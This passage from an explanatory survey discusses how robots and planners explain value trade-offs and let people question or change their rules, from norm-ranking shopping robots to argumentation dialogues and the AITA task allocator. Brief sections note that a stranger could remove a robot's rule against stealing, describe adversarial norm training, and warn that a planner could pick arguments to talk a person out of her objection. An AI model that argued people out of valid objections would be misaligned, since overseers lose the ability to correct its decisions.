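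This is a promising idea for machines that can't report their own weights, but Montese has not yet tested it on people. The explanation can include only goals on the analyst's list. It would also show that safety came first on this occasion, but not how much risk the car would accept to save a minute.

Even a perfect record of someone's behaviour may not show what they prioritise. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) studied the reverse problem, in which a robot learns a person's weights from demonstrations. If someone carries a cup past a laptop at varying distances, the robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the distance or was busy keeping the cup upright. Their robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, tells the person which ones it is unsure about, and asks for new demonstrations with those in mind. In a study with a real robot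 arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after such a request than when they got no guidance or only watched the robot.

A teammate trying to work out a robot's priorities could also set up the informative cases deliberately. *CRED* (2026) does this with people, showing them pairs of robot trajectories and inferring their weights from the ones they pick. For the delivery robot, a teammate could set up pairs of routes that break even at 1, 2 and 3 minutes per disturbance and see where its choice changes. This assumes that the robot uses the same weights throughout. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) recovered several goals that alternated within a single run, using data from mice in a labyrinth and from robot arms. If the delivery robot switched goals in this way, a single value of $k$ would average priorities that it applied at different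 times.

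## A robot that answers for its rules and lets people change them

A robot that must refuse some trade-offs, however large the benefit, cannot rely on a weighted sum. In *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019) gave a simulated shopping robot norms, or rules about what it must or must not do, and ranked one absolutely above the other. People can ask the robot in English which rules it followed, which it broke and why.

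In their example, the robot's owner wants a pair of glasses and a watch but has given it enough money for only one. The robot has a rule to bring back everything she wants and a rule against stealing. It can bring back both items only by walking out without paying for one, so it has to break one of the rules.

### Choosing which rule to break

The researchers wrote the rules in a version of temporal logic, the formal language that Fouilhé's planner used for new goals. With $\Box$ for "always" and $\Diamond$ for "eventually", the two rules for an object $o$ are

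$$\Box\,\neg\big(\mathit{leave} \wedge \mathit{holding}(o) \wedge \neg\,\mathit{bought}(o)\big)$$

$$\Diamond\,\big(\mathit{leave} \wedge \mathit{holding}(o)\big).$$

The first rule forbids the robot to leave the store with an object it hasn't bought. The second rule requires it to eventually leave with the object. The robot counts how many objects it breaks each rule for, so bringing home one item is better than none, and stealing one is less bad than stealing two.

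Each rule also has a priority level and a weight. If $v_i$ is the number of objects for which rule $i$ fails and $w_i$ is the rule's weight, the cost at level $z$ is

$$C_z = \sum_{i \text{ at level } z} w_i\,v_i.$$

The robot looks for the behaviour with the lowest cost at the highest level, and uses lower levels only to break ties. The rule against stealing is at level 1 and the shopping rule is at level 0. With both weights set to 1, the costs are:

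| Behaviour | Level 1: items stolen | Level 0: items not brought home |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the glasses and leave | 0 | 1 |
| Buy the watch and leave | 0 | 1 |
| Leave with nothing | 0 | 2 |
| Buy the watch and steal the glasses | 1 | 0 |
| Steal both | 2 | 0 |

The first two behaviours tie for best, and in the example the robot buys the glasses. If both rules were on the same level, the robot would trade one off against the other according to their weights, as in the delivery robot's cost function, and would steal the second item whenever the shopping rule had the larger weight.

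As with the delivery robot, a huge weight on the rule against stealing cannot safely replace an absolute limit. *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* (Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, 2020) points out that this weight would have to exceed the sum of all the smaller weights, which is hard to guarantee if nobody knows how many objects the robot will encounter.

### Asking why

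The papers print several short exchanges about this shopping trip that together form one conversation. The owner starts with factual questions. The robot lists its two rules but doesn't say which ranks higher. It reports that it picked up the glasses, bought them and left, and it admits that it broke a rule by leaving without the watch.

She then asks why it didn't leave the store with everything. The program answers "why" questions in three steps:

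1. It checks that the question is based on a true premise. If she had asked why it didn't buy anything, it would have replied that it bought the glasses.
2. It checks whether the robot could have done otherwise, by planning with that as its only goal. Had she asked why it didn't *buy* everything, it would have replied that this was impossible.
3. It adds what she asked about as a temporary rule, ranked above all the others, and plans again. This produces the best behaviour that would have satisfied her, which the program compares with what the robot did.

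Here the best alternative is to buy the watch and steal the glasses. The robot replies that it could have left with everything, "but that would have broken more important rules." The owner can ask how it would have done that, which rules it would have broken, and why that would have been worse. The robot answers the last question by saying that leaving with glasses it hasn't paid for is worse than leaving without the watch.

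With that answer, the robot discloses a ranking that its owner can dispute. The answer is also faithful, because the planner and the explanation use the same rules and priorities. In *Explaining in Time*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021) argue that any robot's explanation should reflect the norms that actually determined its behaviour.

But the owner still can't tell how firm the ranking is. The robot would use the same words if the rule against stealing were on the same level as the shopping rule and weighed only slightly more. In that case, the robot might steal if two items were missing and one theft could get her both. She would have to ask about other situations to find out.

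The owner learns more from the robot's answer when there is a tie. If she asks why it bought the glasses, it replies that it could have avoided buying them without breaking more important rules, and would then have bought the watch. She learns that its choice was arbitrary. If she needed the watch more, she now knows that its rules don't include that need.

The robot can't give some useful answers. When it replies that buying everything was impossible, it doesn't mention the money. Eifler's planner had the same limitation, and the 2020 paper acknowledges that the robot's program doesn't try to find out what made a request impossible. The program also assumes that the robot always carries out the best plan under its rules, so the robot can admit to breaking a rule but can't admit that the alternative would have been better.

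### Trying out a change before making it

Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019) extended the system in *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* so that the owner can also change the rules by talking to it. She can try out a change first by starting a sentence with "suppose".

In the example, she asks the robot to suppose that it didn't have to leave the store holding everything. The robot plans the trip again without that rule and keeps the result in memory to answer her questions. It tells her that its only rule would be the one against stealing, and that it would simply have left the store and broken no rules. If she then says "Make it so", the robot actually deletes the shopping rule.

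The hypothetical robot breaks no rules but comes home with nothing. An owner who only wanted it to stop reporting the missing watch as a violation would see that deleting the rule goes too far. She would learn this before the change took effect, without having to understand the planner. The mountain coordinator could do the same by asking the planner to suppose that it had no rule about the reserve. If it replied that it would search the second valley, she would know that this rule was keeping the drone on the ground.

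The owner can also change the rules directly. If she tells the robot that it must not leave the store, it adds that rule to its list. If she asks again which rules it broke, its answer now includes leaving the store, because it applies the new rule to the trip it has already made. If she tells it that it *may* leave the store, it removes the rule.

A new rule goes to the top of the ranking, above the rule against stealing. Kasenberg and colleagues hope to relax this simplification. If the owner, annoyed about the watch, tells the robot again that it must leave the store holding everything, that instruction will outrank the ban on theft, and the robot's best plan next time will be to steal. The coordinator could cause a similar problem by removing the reserve rule for one flight and restoring it afterwards. The reserve rule would then rank above every other rule, including any that used to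 outrank it.

A "suppose" question would expose both problems, if the person thought to ask one. Kasenberg and colleagues suggest that the robot could instead show what it would do with the new rule at several priorities and ask the person which is best. For now, people can add a rule as the top priority or delete one, but they can't move a rule to second place or limit a change to a single trip.

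### What readers thought of the answers

Kasenberg and colleagues tested the explanations, but not the rule changes, on 89 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person read five transcripts of conversations with the robot. One version contained the system's own answers. A vague version, written by the researchers, mentioned "more important rules" without identifying them. A literal version had the same content as the system's answers, but with word-for-word translations of the logical formulas, such as "always not leave the store and holding thing and not bought thing".

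After each transcript, people rated on a five-point scale whether they understood what the robot was trying to communicate (intelligibility), whether they understood how it makes decisions (mental model), and whether they trusted it to obey norms in a principled way (trust).

| Rating | Variation explained by the version | System's answers against vague ones | System's answers against literal ones |
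|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligibility | 25% | Higher ($p < .001$) | Higher ($p < .001$) |
| Mental model | 28% | Higher ($p = .001$) | Higher ($p < .001$) |
| Trust | 12% | Not significant ($p = .060$) | Higher ($p = .004$) |

The paper concludes that people trusted the system more than both alternatives, but the figures support this only for the literal version. The group's 2020 paper makes only that narrower claim.

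The mental model result is the least convincing. People reported that they understood how the robot makes decisions, but nobody asked them to predict what it would do with different items or more money. The 2020 paper also warns that the study shouldn't count as support for the explanation algorithm, because the versions differed mainly in their wording. The experiment shows that people prefer a clear English sentence to a garbled formula, but not whether they can use the robot's answers to catch a bad ranking. The paper on changing rules reports no test with people.

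### Who writes the rules, and who may change them

The robot can discuss only rules that consist of a single "always" or "eventually" followed by conditions joined by "and". "Never fly while the battery is low" would fit, but "Stay in reserve until the ground party is back" would not, because the language software can't handle "until", even though the planner's logic includes it. A person also has to specify a rule exactly to remove it.

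Designers have to supply the original rules, their ranking and an English phrase for every fact the rules mention. This is a lot of work, but it makes the ranking explicit. Yamazaki (2026) says in *Who Decides the Trade-off?* that when an agent built on a language model can't meet all its constraints, random sampling currently determines which one it gives up, so nobody can predict or audit the choice.

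The explanation algorithm also works only when each action has one known result, so it could not compare two uses of a drone that has a one-in-ten chance of finding the walker. Its running time grows exponentially with the number of rules, which would be a problem for a robot with many rules.

For a team, the most serious gap is that the robot obeys anyone who talks to it. A stranger in the shop could tell it that it may leave with things it hasn't bought. Kasenberg and colleagues suggest letting only trusted users remove rules, and perhaps making some moral rules permanent. Later work from the same laboratory, Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams (2022), in *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications*, calls for robots that check whether a person is authorised to give an instruction and state their reasons when they reject one. (The section on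 AI teammates that explain themselves covers how people react to a machine that disobeys.)

In *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, Olson and Forbus (2023) describe a program that learns norms from what people tell it but checks each new norm against five fixed principles, including a ban on harming others. It judges that kicking a dog is wrong, however often someone tells it that doing so is good. To test the program, they collected 133 descriptions of misbehaviour from studies of moral development and trained it on the opposite of the usual verdicts. They report that it kept its moral judgements and still learned conventions, such as how people eat. However, teammates could not correct a badly worded principle by talking to the program.

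SocialBot, a chat program described in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026), handles exceptions better than the earlier shopping robot. It stores each person's privacy rules separately. If someone forbids it to share her medical records and later allows it to tell her husband about her prescriptions, it treats the permission as an exception and keeps the rest of the ban. A narrow ban similarly limits a broad permission, whichever came first. But a broad ban cancels any narrower permission she gave earlier, which she may not have intended. SocialBot has no "suppose" question that would warn her.

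SocialBot responded correctly in all 1,536 test dialogues, which the researchers created themselves to cover every type of conflict. It can't weigh one person's rules against another's, and when a rule stops it from answering, it replies only that it can't say.

### When ranking the rules isn't enough

Ranking whole rules doesn't settle which item the shopping robot should buy, since the same rule covers both the glasses and the watch. *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints* (Jones, Wray and Laird, 2026) gives a naval example with higher stakes. An uncrewed ship has standing orders to protect merchant vessels from pirates. Four attacks begin at once, and it can stop only one. Each attack triggers the same duty, so no ranking of duties can help the ship choose between them.

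Jones and colleagues ask what an agent would need to know to choose well in such cases and justify its choice. It would first have to diagnose the conflict. Two rules may contradict each other, or they may be compatible in general but impossible to satisfy together with the time, space or fuel available. In other cases the agent is only uncertain about the facts. In the pirate attacks, the ship has the same duty to each of the four merchants but not enough time to fulfil all four, so it needs information that distinguishes the merchants.

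In 1,000 simulated runs of this scenario, the ship prevented the most ransom on average when it combined each merchant's likely ransom with the chance of arriving in time. It prevented less when it went to the nearest merchant or the most valuable one. The combined strategy requires the ship to measure its duty in money. Its orders didn't contain that value judgement, and a commander might care more about the crews than about the ransoms. To justify its choice honestly, the ship would have to tell her that it had ranked the attacks by ransom.

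A second case shows that the importance of a duty can depend on the situation. A sailor has fallen overboard from a ship that has urgent orders to return to base and enough fuel for only a limited search. If the ship simply weighs rescue against returning, it sometimes abandons a sailor it has already spotted. Jones and colleagues argue that people treat rescue as a duty once the person is in sight. A policy of ending the search when fuel runs low, but never leaving a sailor who has been spotted, did nearly as well in the simulations. The shopping robot's logic could express this as a rule never to head for port while a sailor is in sight and not yet aboard, but someone would have to think of that rule before the voyage.

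The ship also needs to know its other options and which reports to trust. In another scenario, it must choose between stopping pirates and inspecting an unidentified object adrift in the shipping lane. If it recognises that its aerial drone can mark the object with a beacon, it can deal with the pirates first and inspect the object later. If it learns that most merchant ships now carry water cannons, it should protect those without them, but it should trust a memo from command about this more than a social media post.

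Jones and colleagues sort these needs into seven kinds of knowledge, and none of the ten earlier approaches they compared covers all seven. They thought it evident how each piece of information bears on the conflict, and didn't study what people would decide in these scenarios. But people could agree that a merchant's ransom is relevant and still disagree about how much it should count.

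## Dialogues in which people challenge the machine's reasons

The owner of Kasenberg's shopping robot can question it and change its rules, but if she thinks one of its reasons is mistaken, the robot can't take in her objection and answer it. Researchers in computational argumentation build programs that can. Many start from a 1995 model by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung, which reduces a debate to a set of arguments and a record of which argument attacks which. In this model, a person can consistently accept several arguments if none attacks another and, between them, they counter every attack from outside.

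### Asking whether a plan can work

*Argument Schemes and Dialogue for Explainable Planning* (Mahesar and Parsons, 2021) applies this model to a planner. An argument scheme is a template for a common kind of argument, and it comes with critical questions, which are standard ways to challenge that kind of argument.

Their example is a tower of three blocks, with A on B and B on C. The goal is to have C on top of A, with B on the table. The planner proposes to take A off B, take B off C, and put C on A. The user has to begin by asking whether this plan could be a solution, and the planner replies with an argument that goes through the plan step by step. After that, the questions she may ask depend on which of the planner's arguments she is questioning:

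| The planner's argument | What the user may ask about |
|---|---|
| The plan solves the problem | Whether an action, a state or a goal is possible |
| An action achieves a goal | Whether an action or a state is possible |
| An action is possible | Whether a state is possible |
| A state comes about | Whether an action is possible |

If a person asks whether the planner can take A off B, it replies that A is on B and has nothing on top of it, which is all the action requires. The two sides take turns. The person may go back to an earlier argument but can't ask the same question twice about the same part of the plan.

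The dialogue can end in three ways. If the planner can't construct an answer, the plan is invalid. If the user has asked every possible question and received an answer to each, the plan is valid and the explanation acceptable. If the user stops asking before then, the system records the explanation as acceptable without judging whether the plan is valid. It would do the same if a coordinator stopped only to answer her radio. In the paper's sample dialogue, the user stops after two questions.

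Mahesar and Parsons prove that the planner can answer every question about a valid plan and that a rational user will accept its explanation. However, their rational user believes only the facts in the planning model. The mountain coordinator has just heard a whistle from the second valley, which isn't in the model. All four questions are also about whether something is possible, and she doesn't doubt that the drone can stay on the ground. She wants to know why staying is better than searching, but she can't ask that under these rules.

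### Objecting to a premise

Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues*, let the person bring in facts of her own. Their dialogue has four moves:

| Move | Who may make it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The person | To open the dialogue, or to ask about a premise the machine has used |
| Support | The machine | In reply to a query, if it has a new argument |
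| Refute | Either | Against a premise or conclusion of the other side, with a new counterargument |
| Understand | Either | When no other move is available |

The two sides take turns, and the dialogue ends when the person plays "understand". It has to end because each side knows a finite number of things and can't repeat itself. Playing "understand" doesn't commit anyone to agreeing. *DR-HAI* (2024), a short paper by the same group, calls the closing move "agree to disagree".

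Suppose the coordinator asks why the drone is on the ground. The planner replies that the second valley is empty and that a drone with nobody to look for should stay in reserve. She refutes the first premise by citing the whistle. The planner has no counterargument, so it plays "understand". She has nothing to add and does the same, which ends the dialogue with the drone still on the ground.

The paper's abstract example ends this way, with the person's last objection unanswered. Vasileiou and colleagues nevertheless prove that every finished dialogue is successful, by which they mean that the machine's arguments would be enough for the person to derive the machine's decision from the machine's point of view. This is a reasonable aim for an explanation, but the coordinator was trying to correct the planner, and none of the four moves changes what the planner knows. *DR-HAI* suggests that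 users could use what they learn to repair the robot's model, but they would have to do this outside the dialogue.

The dialogues can also become very long. In simulations where the machine's knowledge consisted of about 200 logical formulas, a dialogue about one decision took between 9 and 21 moves on average, depending on how much the two sides disagreed. With 800,000 formulas, it took between 402 and 556 moves.

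Vasileiou and colleagues tested their approach by giving people a story about Roomie, a home robot that won't connect to the internet. Of the 97 people who finished, 49 read a single explanation that a program had chosen to fill assumed gaps in their knowledge. The other 48 could continue the conversation by picking from four prewritten questions. Everyone then took a multiple-choice test on what was wrong with Roomie and rated their satisfaction.

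| Group | People | Comprehension (out of 4) | Satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single explanation | 49 | 0.30 | 2.94 |
| Dialogue | 48 | 2.60 | 3.57 |
| Dialogue, one question only | 11 | 1.18 | 3.09 |
| Dialogue, more than one question | 37 | 3.02 | 3.74 |

The differences between the two main groups were significant, but people who read the single explanation scored strangely low. Each test question had four options, so guessing would earn 1.0 on average, and they did much worse than that. The introduction to the story may have misled them by saying that a flashing light suggested the internet port was in use, which was one of the wrong answers in the test (the battery was actually low). The dialogue group probably learned the real causes from Roomie's replies, while the others probably didn't receive all of them. A longer single explanation with the same facts would have been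 a fairer comparison.

The people who asked more questions also chose to do so, and may already have been more motivated. Participants could not type their own objections, and they could stop whenever they liked, although the formal rules allow "understand" only when the person has nothing left to ask or refute. The study therefore gives some evidence that people will use a menu of challenges, but it doesn't show whether they would accept the full set of rules. The story also contained no conflict between goals.

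### Arguments that name a value

The coordinator and the planner could exchange facts without mentioning why a search is worthwhile. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2007), in *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action*, use a scheme that includes this reason in the argument. Each argument has the form "in these circumstances, we should do this action, to reach this new state of affairs, which achieves this goal, which promotes this value." The coordinator might argue that the walker is missing and the drone has charge for one flight, so the drone should search the second valley. The team would then have pictures of the whole valley and could find the walker, which would save a life.

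Separating the state, the goal and the value is useful because each allows different alternatives. *Computational Representation of Practical Argument* (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, 2006) describes someone in Liverpool who wants to catch a train to London, where a friend is about to leave for Australia. If the reason is the state, being in London by 4.30, the alternatives are other ways to get there, such as driving. If it is the goal, seeing the friend, they could meet at Heathrow Airport. If it is the value, friendship, a phone call and an apology might be enough. Similarly, a planner that gives "keep twenty minutes of charge" as its reason leaves the coordinator little to suggest. If it adds that the charge is there to protect the aircraft, she can look for other ways to protect it.

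The scheme has 17 critical questions, which Atkinson and Bench-Capon group by what the parties disagree about. Two concern the facts of the situation, including whether other agents will do their part. Eight concern how each side has described the problem, such as whether the action is possible or whether the goal promotes the value. The remaining seven concern the choice itself: whether there is another way to get the same benefit, what side effects the action has, and whether it rules out something else worth doing. The last question is the one that matters on the mountain, because searching the valley rules out keeping the reserve.

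### Searching or keeping the reserve

Suppose the reserve exists to avoid losing the aircraft, because a drone low on charge could come down in bad weather. "Search the second valley" promotes saving lives, and "keep the reserve" promotes keeping the aircraft. Each argument attacks the other, because the team can't do both.

Bench-Capon, in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, settles such conflicts with a ranking of values. The ranking belongs to the audience, meaning the people the arguments are supposed to convince. An attack fails if the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. Writing $v(A)$ for the value that argument $A$ promotes and $\succ$ for "ranks above",

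$$A \text{ defeats } B \iff A \text{ attacks } B \ \text{ and not } \ v(B) \succ v(A).$$

If the audience puts lives first, the attack on the search argument fails and the attack on the reserve argument succeeds, so the drone should fly. If it puts the aircraft first, the drone should stay. If it has no ranking, both attacks succeed and either argument is defensible.

Bench-Capon treats a factual argument as free of values and lets it defeat any argument it attacks, however the values are ranked. Suppose a road camera appears to show the walker leaving the second valley, but someone then notices that the camera's clock is a day fast. The camera took the picture the day before, when the walker hadn't yet set out, so it must show somebody else.

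| Arguments so far | Audience puts lives first | Audience puts the aircraft first |
|---|---|---|
| Search and reserve | Search | Reserve |
| Camera shows the walker leaving | Reserve | Reserve |
| Camera's clock is wrong | Search | Reserve |

The two audiences agree on what to do as long as the camera evidence isn't refuted, though they rank the values differently. If it is refuted, they disagree again, possibly without either being wrong about the facts. Each may even think the other has a good argument. In Bench-Capon's example, two people debate income tax, and one wants to promote equality while the other wants to reward enterprise. The first can accept that enterprise deserves a reward, but not at the expense of equality.

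So exchanging facts can end a disagreement about beliefs but may not end one about values. Atkinson and colleagues (2006) say that with complete information, only one choice of beliefs would be rational, but people could still rationally choose different goals and actions. *Computational modelling of practical reasoning* calls the choice between equality and enterprise "a matter of pure choice". This seems too strong as a description of how people decide. Atkinson and colleagues take up the philosopher John Searle's point that people more often arrive at a preference ordering through practical reasoning than start with one. A coordinator who hears what losing the drone would mean for next week's searches might change her ranking. Bench-Capon's rule can show what would follow from her new ranking, but it doesn't model how she might arrive at it.

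### Conclusions that hold under any ranking

Some disputes have the same outcome whichever value people put first. Bench-Capon shows this with a case from the philosophy of law. Hal, who is diabetic, loses his insulin in an accident, breaks into the house of Carla, who is also diabetic, and takes some of her insulin. The argument that Hal must replace it is based on the value of property. The counterargument, that he might be too poor to do so and nobody should die because of poverty, is based on the value of life.

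An audience that puts property first will reject the plea of poverty. An audience that puts life first must also consider the danger to Carla, who may need the insulin herself. That danger defeats the argument that Hal may do anything to save his own life. Nothing then defeats the principle that no one should save himself by endangering someone else, and this principle, which is also based on life, defeats the plea of poverty. Hal therefore has to replace the insulin whether the audience puts property or life first.

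If Carla were a pharmacist who did not need insulin herself, she would not be in danger, and the answer would again depend on the ranking. A mediator could use this kind of analysis to check whether a disagreement about values affects the decision before asking anyone to give way.

If it does make a difference, the dialogue shows where the parties differ but doesn't settle who should yield. *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) considers several experts who judge the same arguments but rank environmental responsibility, infrastructure efficiency and social fairness differently. They therefore disregard different attacks between arguments and can reach different conclusions. A team could combine such views by majority vote or defer to whoever is in command, but each method gives some people's priorities more influence than others'. The parties could also bargain, which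 the next section covers.

### What the ranking leaves out

Bench-Capon's rule gives each argument exactly one value, and which value it gets can decide the outcome. In the original rescue scene, the drone was in reserve because a ground party might need it, so "Keep the reserve" also promotes saving lives. Both attacks then succeed, and ranking lives against aircraft cannot settle which argument wins. Bench-Capon calls this kind of loop a dilemma, with no rational grounds for choosing either side. Whoever labels the arguments can therefore have as much influence as whoever ranks the values, so a teammate needs to be able to dispute the labels too.

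The rule also ignores amounts. If lives come first, the search takes priority whether the chance of finding the walker is one in ten or one in ten thousand, and even if the flight will almost certainly destroy the drone. Someone could argue that such a small chance isn't worth an aircraft, but that argument would promote keeping the aircraft, which ranks below saving lives, so its attack would fail. The shopping robot's priority levels were just as absolute, which suits a ban on stealing. But the coordinator and the planner may agree that lives matter more than equipment and still disagree about how much risk to accept. The delivery robot's exchange rate would be more useful for that dispute.

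### Who supplies the arguments

A planner can generate arguments from its own model. Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe a map of possible situations and the actions that lead from one to another, with each step marked as promoting, demoting or not affecting each value. A program can derive both arguments and objections from this map. *Value-based Practical Reasoning* (2022) applies a similar method to whole plans, which attack one another when they conflict. In both cases, a designer has to decide in advance which values to include and which steps promote them, so the planner can't generate arguments about a value the designer left out, such as the ground party's safety.

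Atkinson and colleagues (2006) also describe two programs, one of them an online discussion forum, that use the scheme to structure arguments between people, who can supply reasons that no designer thought of. In a mixed team, the planner would need to argue from its model, and the coordinator would need to be able to add what the model lacks.

A planner may choose its arguments to win. Bench-Capon ends his paper with advice on where to add an argument so that a given conclusion stands or falls. This advice would help a coordinator find the weak point in a plan, but it would equally help a machine talk her out of her objection. The arguments explain the decision faithfully only if the planner used them to make it. If the planner chose by adding up weighted scores and a second program wrote the arguments afterwards, the coordinator could defeat every argument without affecting the decision.

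*Interactive Explanations to Resolve Misalignments in Behaviour Support Agents* (Wolff, de Boer and colleagues, 2025) describes a dialogue in which a user's objections change an agent that recommends activities such as exercise. When the user rejects a recommendation, the agent states the goal, the action and the circumstances behind the recommendation, and she picks the part that seems wrong. If the mistake follows from something the agent treats as certain, it shows her the relevant facts and she deletes the false ones. Otherwise, she says what she would have preferred. If the agent had considered that option and ranked it lower, it shows her the preference responsible, and she can reverse it. If the option is new to the agent, she adds it, along with its conditions and its place in the ranking.

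This dialogue can distinguish a wrong fact from a wrong ranking, which Yuan's scouts couldn't do when a commander rejected their plan. Wolff and colleagues hadn't yet tested it with users. They say some of the agent's knowledge should probably be off limits for safety reasons, and that the agent may need to distinguish a permanent change from a temporary exception. The user can ask "why not this instead?" but not "what if?", so she can't preview a change as the shopping robot's owner could.

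### From speech to arguments

In most of these systems, people choose from a menu or someone writes their arguments in formal logic. A language model could let the coordinator speak normally. It would extract her premises, her conclusion and the value behind it, then pass them to the formal system. This would remove the most artificial part of the dialogue, but the outcome would depend on how well the model interprets her.

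In an example from Wolff and colleagues, a user tells the agent, "I don't want to go running because it is raining". She may mean that the agent hasn't noticed the rain, that she would rather avoid running in it, or that running should never be an option in wet weather. Each meaning calls for a different correction. On the mountain, "We can't just leave the walker out there" could mean that the walker is in the second valley or that lives matter more than aircraft. If the language model chooses the wrong meaning, the formal system might correctly work out the consequences of a ranking that the coordinator never proposed.

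The language model in Fouilhé's planner usually interpreted questions correctly, but the questions were about a known list of goals. Arguments are likely to be harder to interpret, because people often leave out the premise or value that connects their reason to their conclusion. The model then has to guess the missing part, and its guess will look just like something the person said.

Argument dialogues provide a natural place to catch such errors. Dialectical Reconciliation keeps a shared record of every argument, called a commitment store, as does Mahesar and Parsons' system. The planner could show the coordinator its version of her argument, including the value it has assigned, and wait for her to confirm it before adding it to the record. A quick confirmation might be enough for a fact, but a change of ranking that will affect later flights deserves a more careful one.

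Language models can also translate the machine's formal arguments into plain language. *DR-HAI* proposes this role for them because they write fluently but can be inconsistent in complex reasoning. The studies it cites for this weakness date from 2021 to 2023, and current models may reason much better. Even so, formal arguments are useful because each premise is separate, so a person can point to the one she rejects. If a plain-language summary left out a premise, she would lose the chance to challenge it.

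## A task allocator that explains its decision as a negotiation

Teammates who understand each other's reasons and still want different things can bargain over who does which job, but this takes time, and people do it badly when they don't know how much work each job is for the others. *'Why not give this work to them?'* (Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2020) describes AITA (AI Task Allocator), a program built at Arizona State University that simulates a negotiation among the team members and announces the result. Anyone who objects can propose another allocation, and AITA shows them how the negotiation would have gone from there.

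### Offers, rejections and reasoning from the end

AITA stores a cost for every person and task, such as the hours the task would take that person. Someone's cost under an allocation $o$ is the sum over the tasks $T_i(o)$ that it gives her:

$$C_i(o) = \sum_{t \in T_i(o)} C_i(t).$$

AITA also has a cost of its own for each allocation, which measures how badly the team as a whole would do.

The people and AITA take turns making offers, starting with AITA. On each turn, the participant offers whichever allocation has the lowest cost for itself among those nobody has offered yet. All the others respond, and a single rejection passes the turn to the next participant. Each extra round multiplies everyone's costs by some factor, because a long negotiation delays the work.

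Whether to reject an offer depends on what would happen next, so the program works backwards. It first lists the offers in the order they would come if somebody rejected each one. The last allocation on the list stands, because nothing remains to replace it. The program then steps back one offer at a time. If $o'$ is the result that would follow a rejection, participant $i$ accepts $o$ when

$$C_i(o) \le C_i(o').$$

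Game theorists call this backward induction. It produces a subgame perfect equilibrium, which means that no one could lower their own cost at any point by acting differently while the others kept to their strategies.

The 2020 paper calls the resulting allocation "fair" in the narrow sense that everyone would rather accept it than go on bargaining, and every earlier offer would have been rejected by at least one participant. This doesn't require equal hours or credit for having done the worst job last week. Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2024), in *‘Why Didn’t You Allocate This Task to Them?’*, replaced "fair" with the clumsier but more modest term "negotiation-aware explicable".

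### Maya, Tom and the ropes

Suppose Maya and Tom have to write the incident report and dry the ropes after a search. The report would take Maya 3 hours and Tom 6. The ropes would take Maya 5 hours and Tom 4. In this example, the best allocation is the one that takes the fewest total hours of work, regardless of delay. The table lists the four possible allocations in the order of the offers.

| Offer | Made by | Maya's hours | Tom's hours | Total |
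|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya writes the report, Tom dries the ropes | AITA | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Tom does both | Maya | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Maya does both | Tom | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Maya dries the ropes, Tom writes the report | AITA | 5 | 6 | 11 |

The last offer would stand. Maya and Tom would therefore each reject doing both jobs, since holding out would leave Maya with 5 hours instead of 8 and Tom with 6 instead of 10. If either rejected the first offer, they would end up with the last one, which is worse for both. So they accept the first offer, and AITA announces it.

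Maya objects. She thinks Tom drafted most of the report on the drive home, and asks why he can't do both jobs. AITA replies with a negotiation tree, which starts from her proposal and leaves out the allocation she is objecting to:

1. Maya proposes that Tom do both. Tom rejects this, because he expects to get away with 6 hours.
2. Tom proposes that Maya do both. Maya rejects this, because she expects to get away with 5 hours.
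3. AITA proposes that Maya dry the ropes and Tom write the report. No other allocation remains, so this one stands.

Maya's proposal would lead to her spending 5 hours on the ropes instead of 3 on the report. The reply is an unusual contrastive explanation because it compares AITA's allocation with that outcome rather than with the proposal itself, which would take none of her time.

The researchers' example has two people and five projects. AITA gives one of them the second and fifth projects, and she asks to do only the fifth. In the tree, her colleague eventually proposes that she do the second, fourth and fifth. By the costs printed in the 2020 paper, her workload would rise from 0.83 to 1.32. But the published tree is only three offers long and doesn't show why she would have to accept the third.

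### Is there always an answer?

Zahedi and colleagues state that AITA can answer every objection in this way. If $o$ is AITA's allocation and $\hat{o}$ is where the tree from person $i$'s proposal ends, the claim is that

$$C_i(\hat{o}) \ge C_i(o).$$

The proof sketch assumes that AITA has everyone's true costs, that each person tries to minimise their own cost, and that nobody deceives anyone. It argues by contradiction. Suppose the tree ended in an allocation with a lower cost for the objector. The others would have accepted that allocation in a negotiation with true costs. But AITA had already simulated such a negotiation, so it would have chosen that allocation itself.

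The last step doesn't follow, because the two negotiations differ. The tree begins with another offer and leaves out AITA's allocation, so people may settle for a result they would have rejected if AITA's allocation had been available. Changing one number in the example makes the claim false, for instance if Maya has hurt her wrist and the report would take her 9 hours.

AITA now opens by proposing that Tom do both jobs, because 10 hours is the lowest total. Maya would offer to dry the ropes if Tom wrote the report, and Tom would propose that she do both. The final offer is then the one that gives Maya the report and Tom the ropes. Tom holds out for it, since it costs him only 4 hours, and Maya would rather have it than 14 hours of doing both. So AITA still gives her the report. If she again asks why Tom can't do both, the tree unfolds exactly as before and leaves her with the ropes, at 5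 hours instead of 9. She was right to object, and AITA has no explanation to give her. (Raising costs by 10% a round to allow for delay doesn't change this.)

The claim may well hold under some further condition, but the published sketch doesn't supply one. Rachmut, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025) are more careful in *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems*. They consider a group of programs, each of which may represent a person, that settles something like a meeting schedule. A person can ask why her meeting isn't at another time, and her program adds up the costs that the change would affect. They call the explanation valid only if the alternative costs at least as much as the original. They prove that a valid explanation exists if the question concerns at most $k$ assignments and no change to $k$ or fewer assignments could improve the schedule. Outside those conditions,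 the search may find no valid explanation. If so, the person has found a better schedule, and the team should probably adopt it.

### Who found the allocation fair

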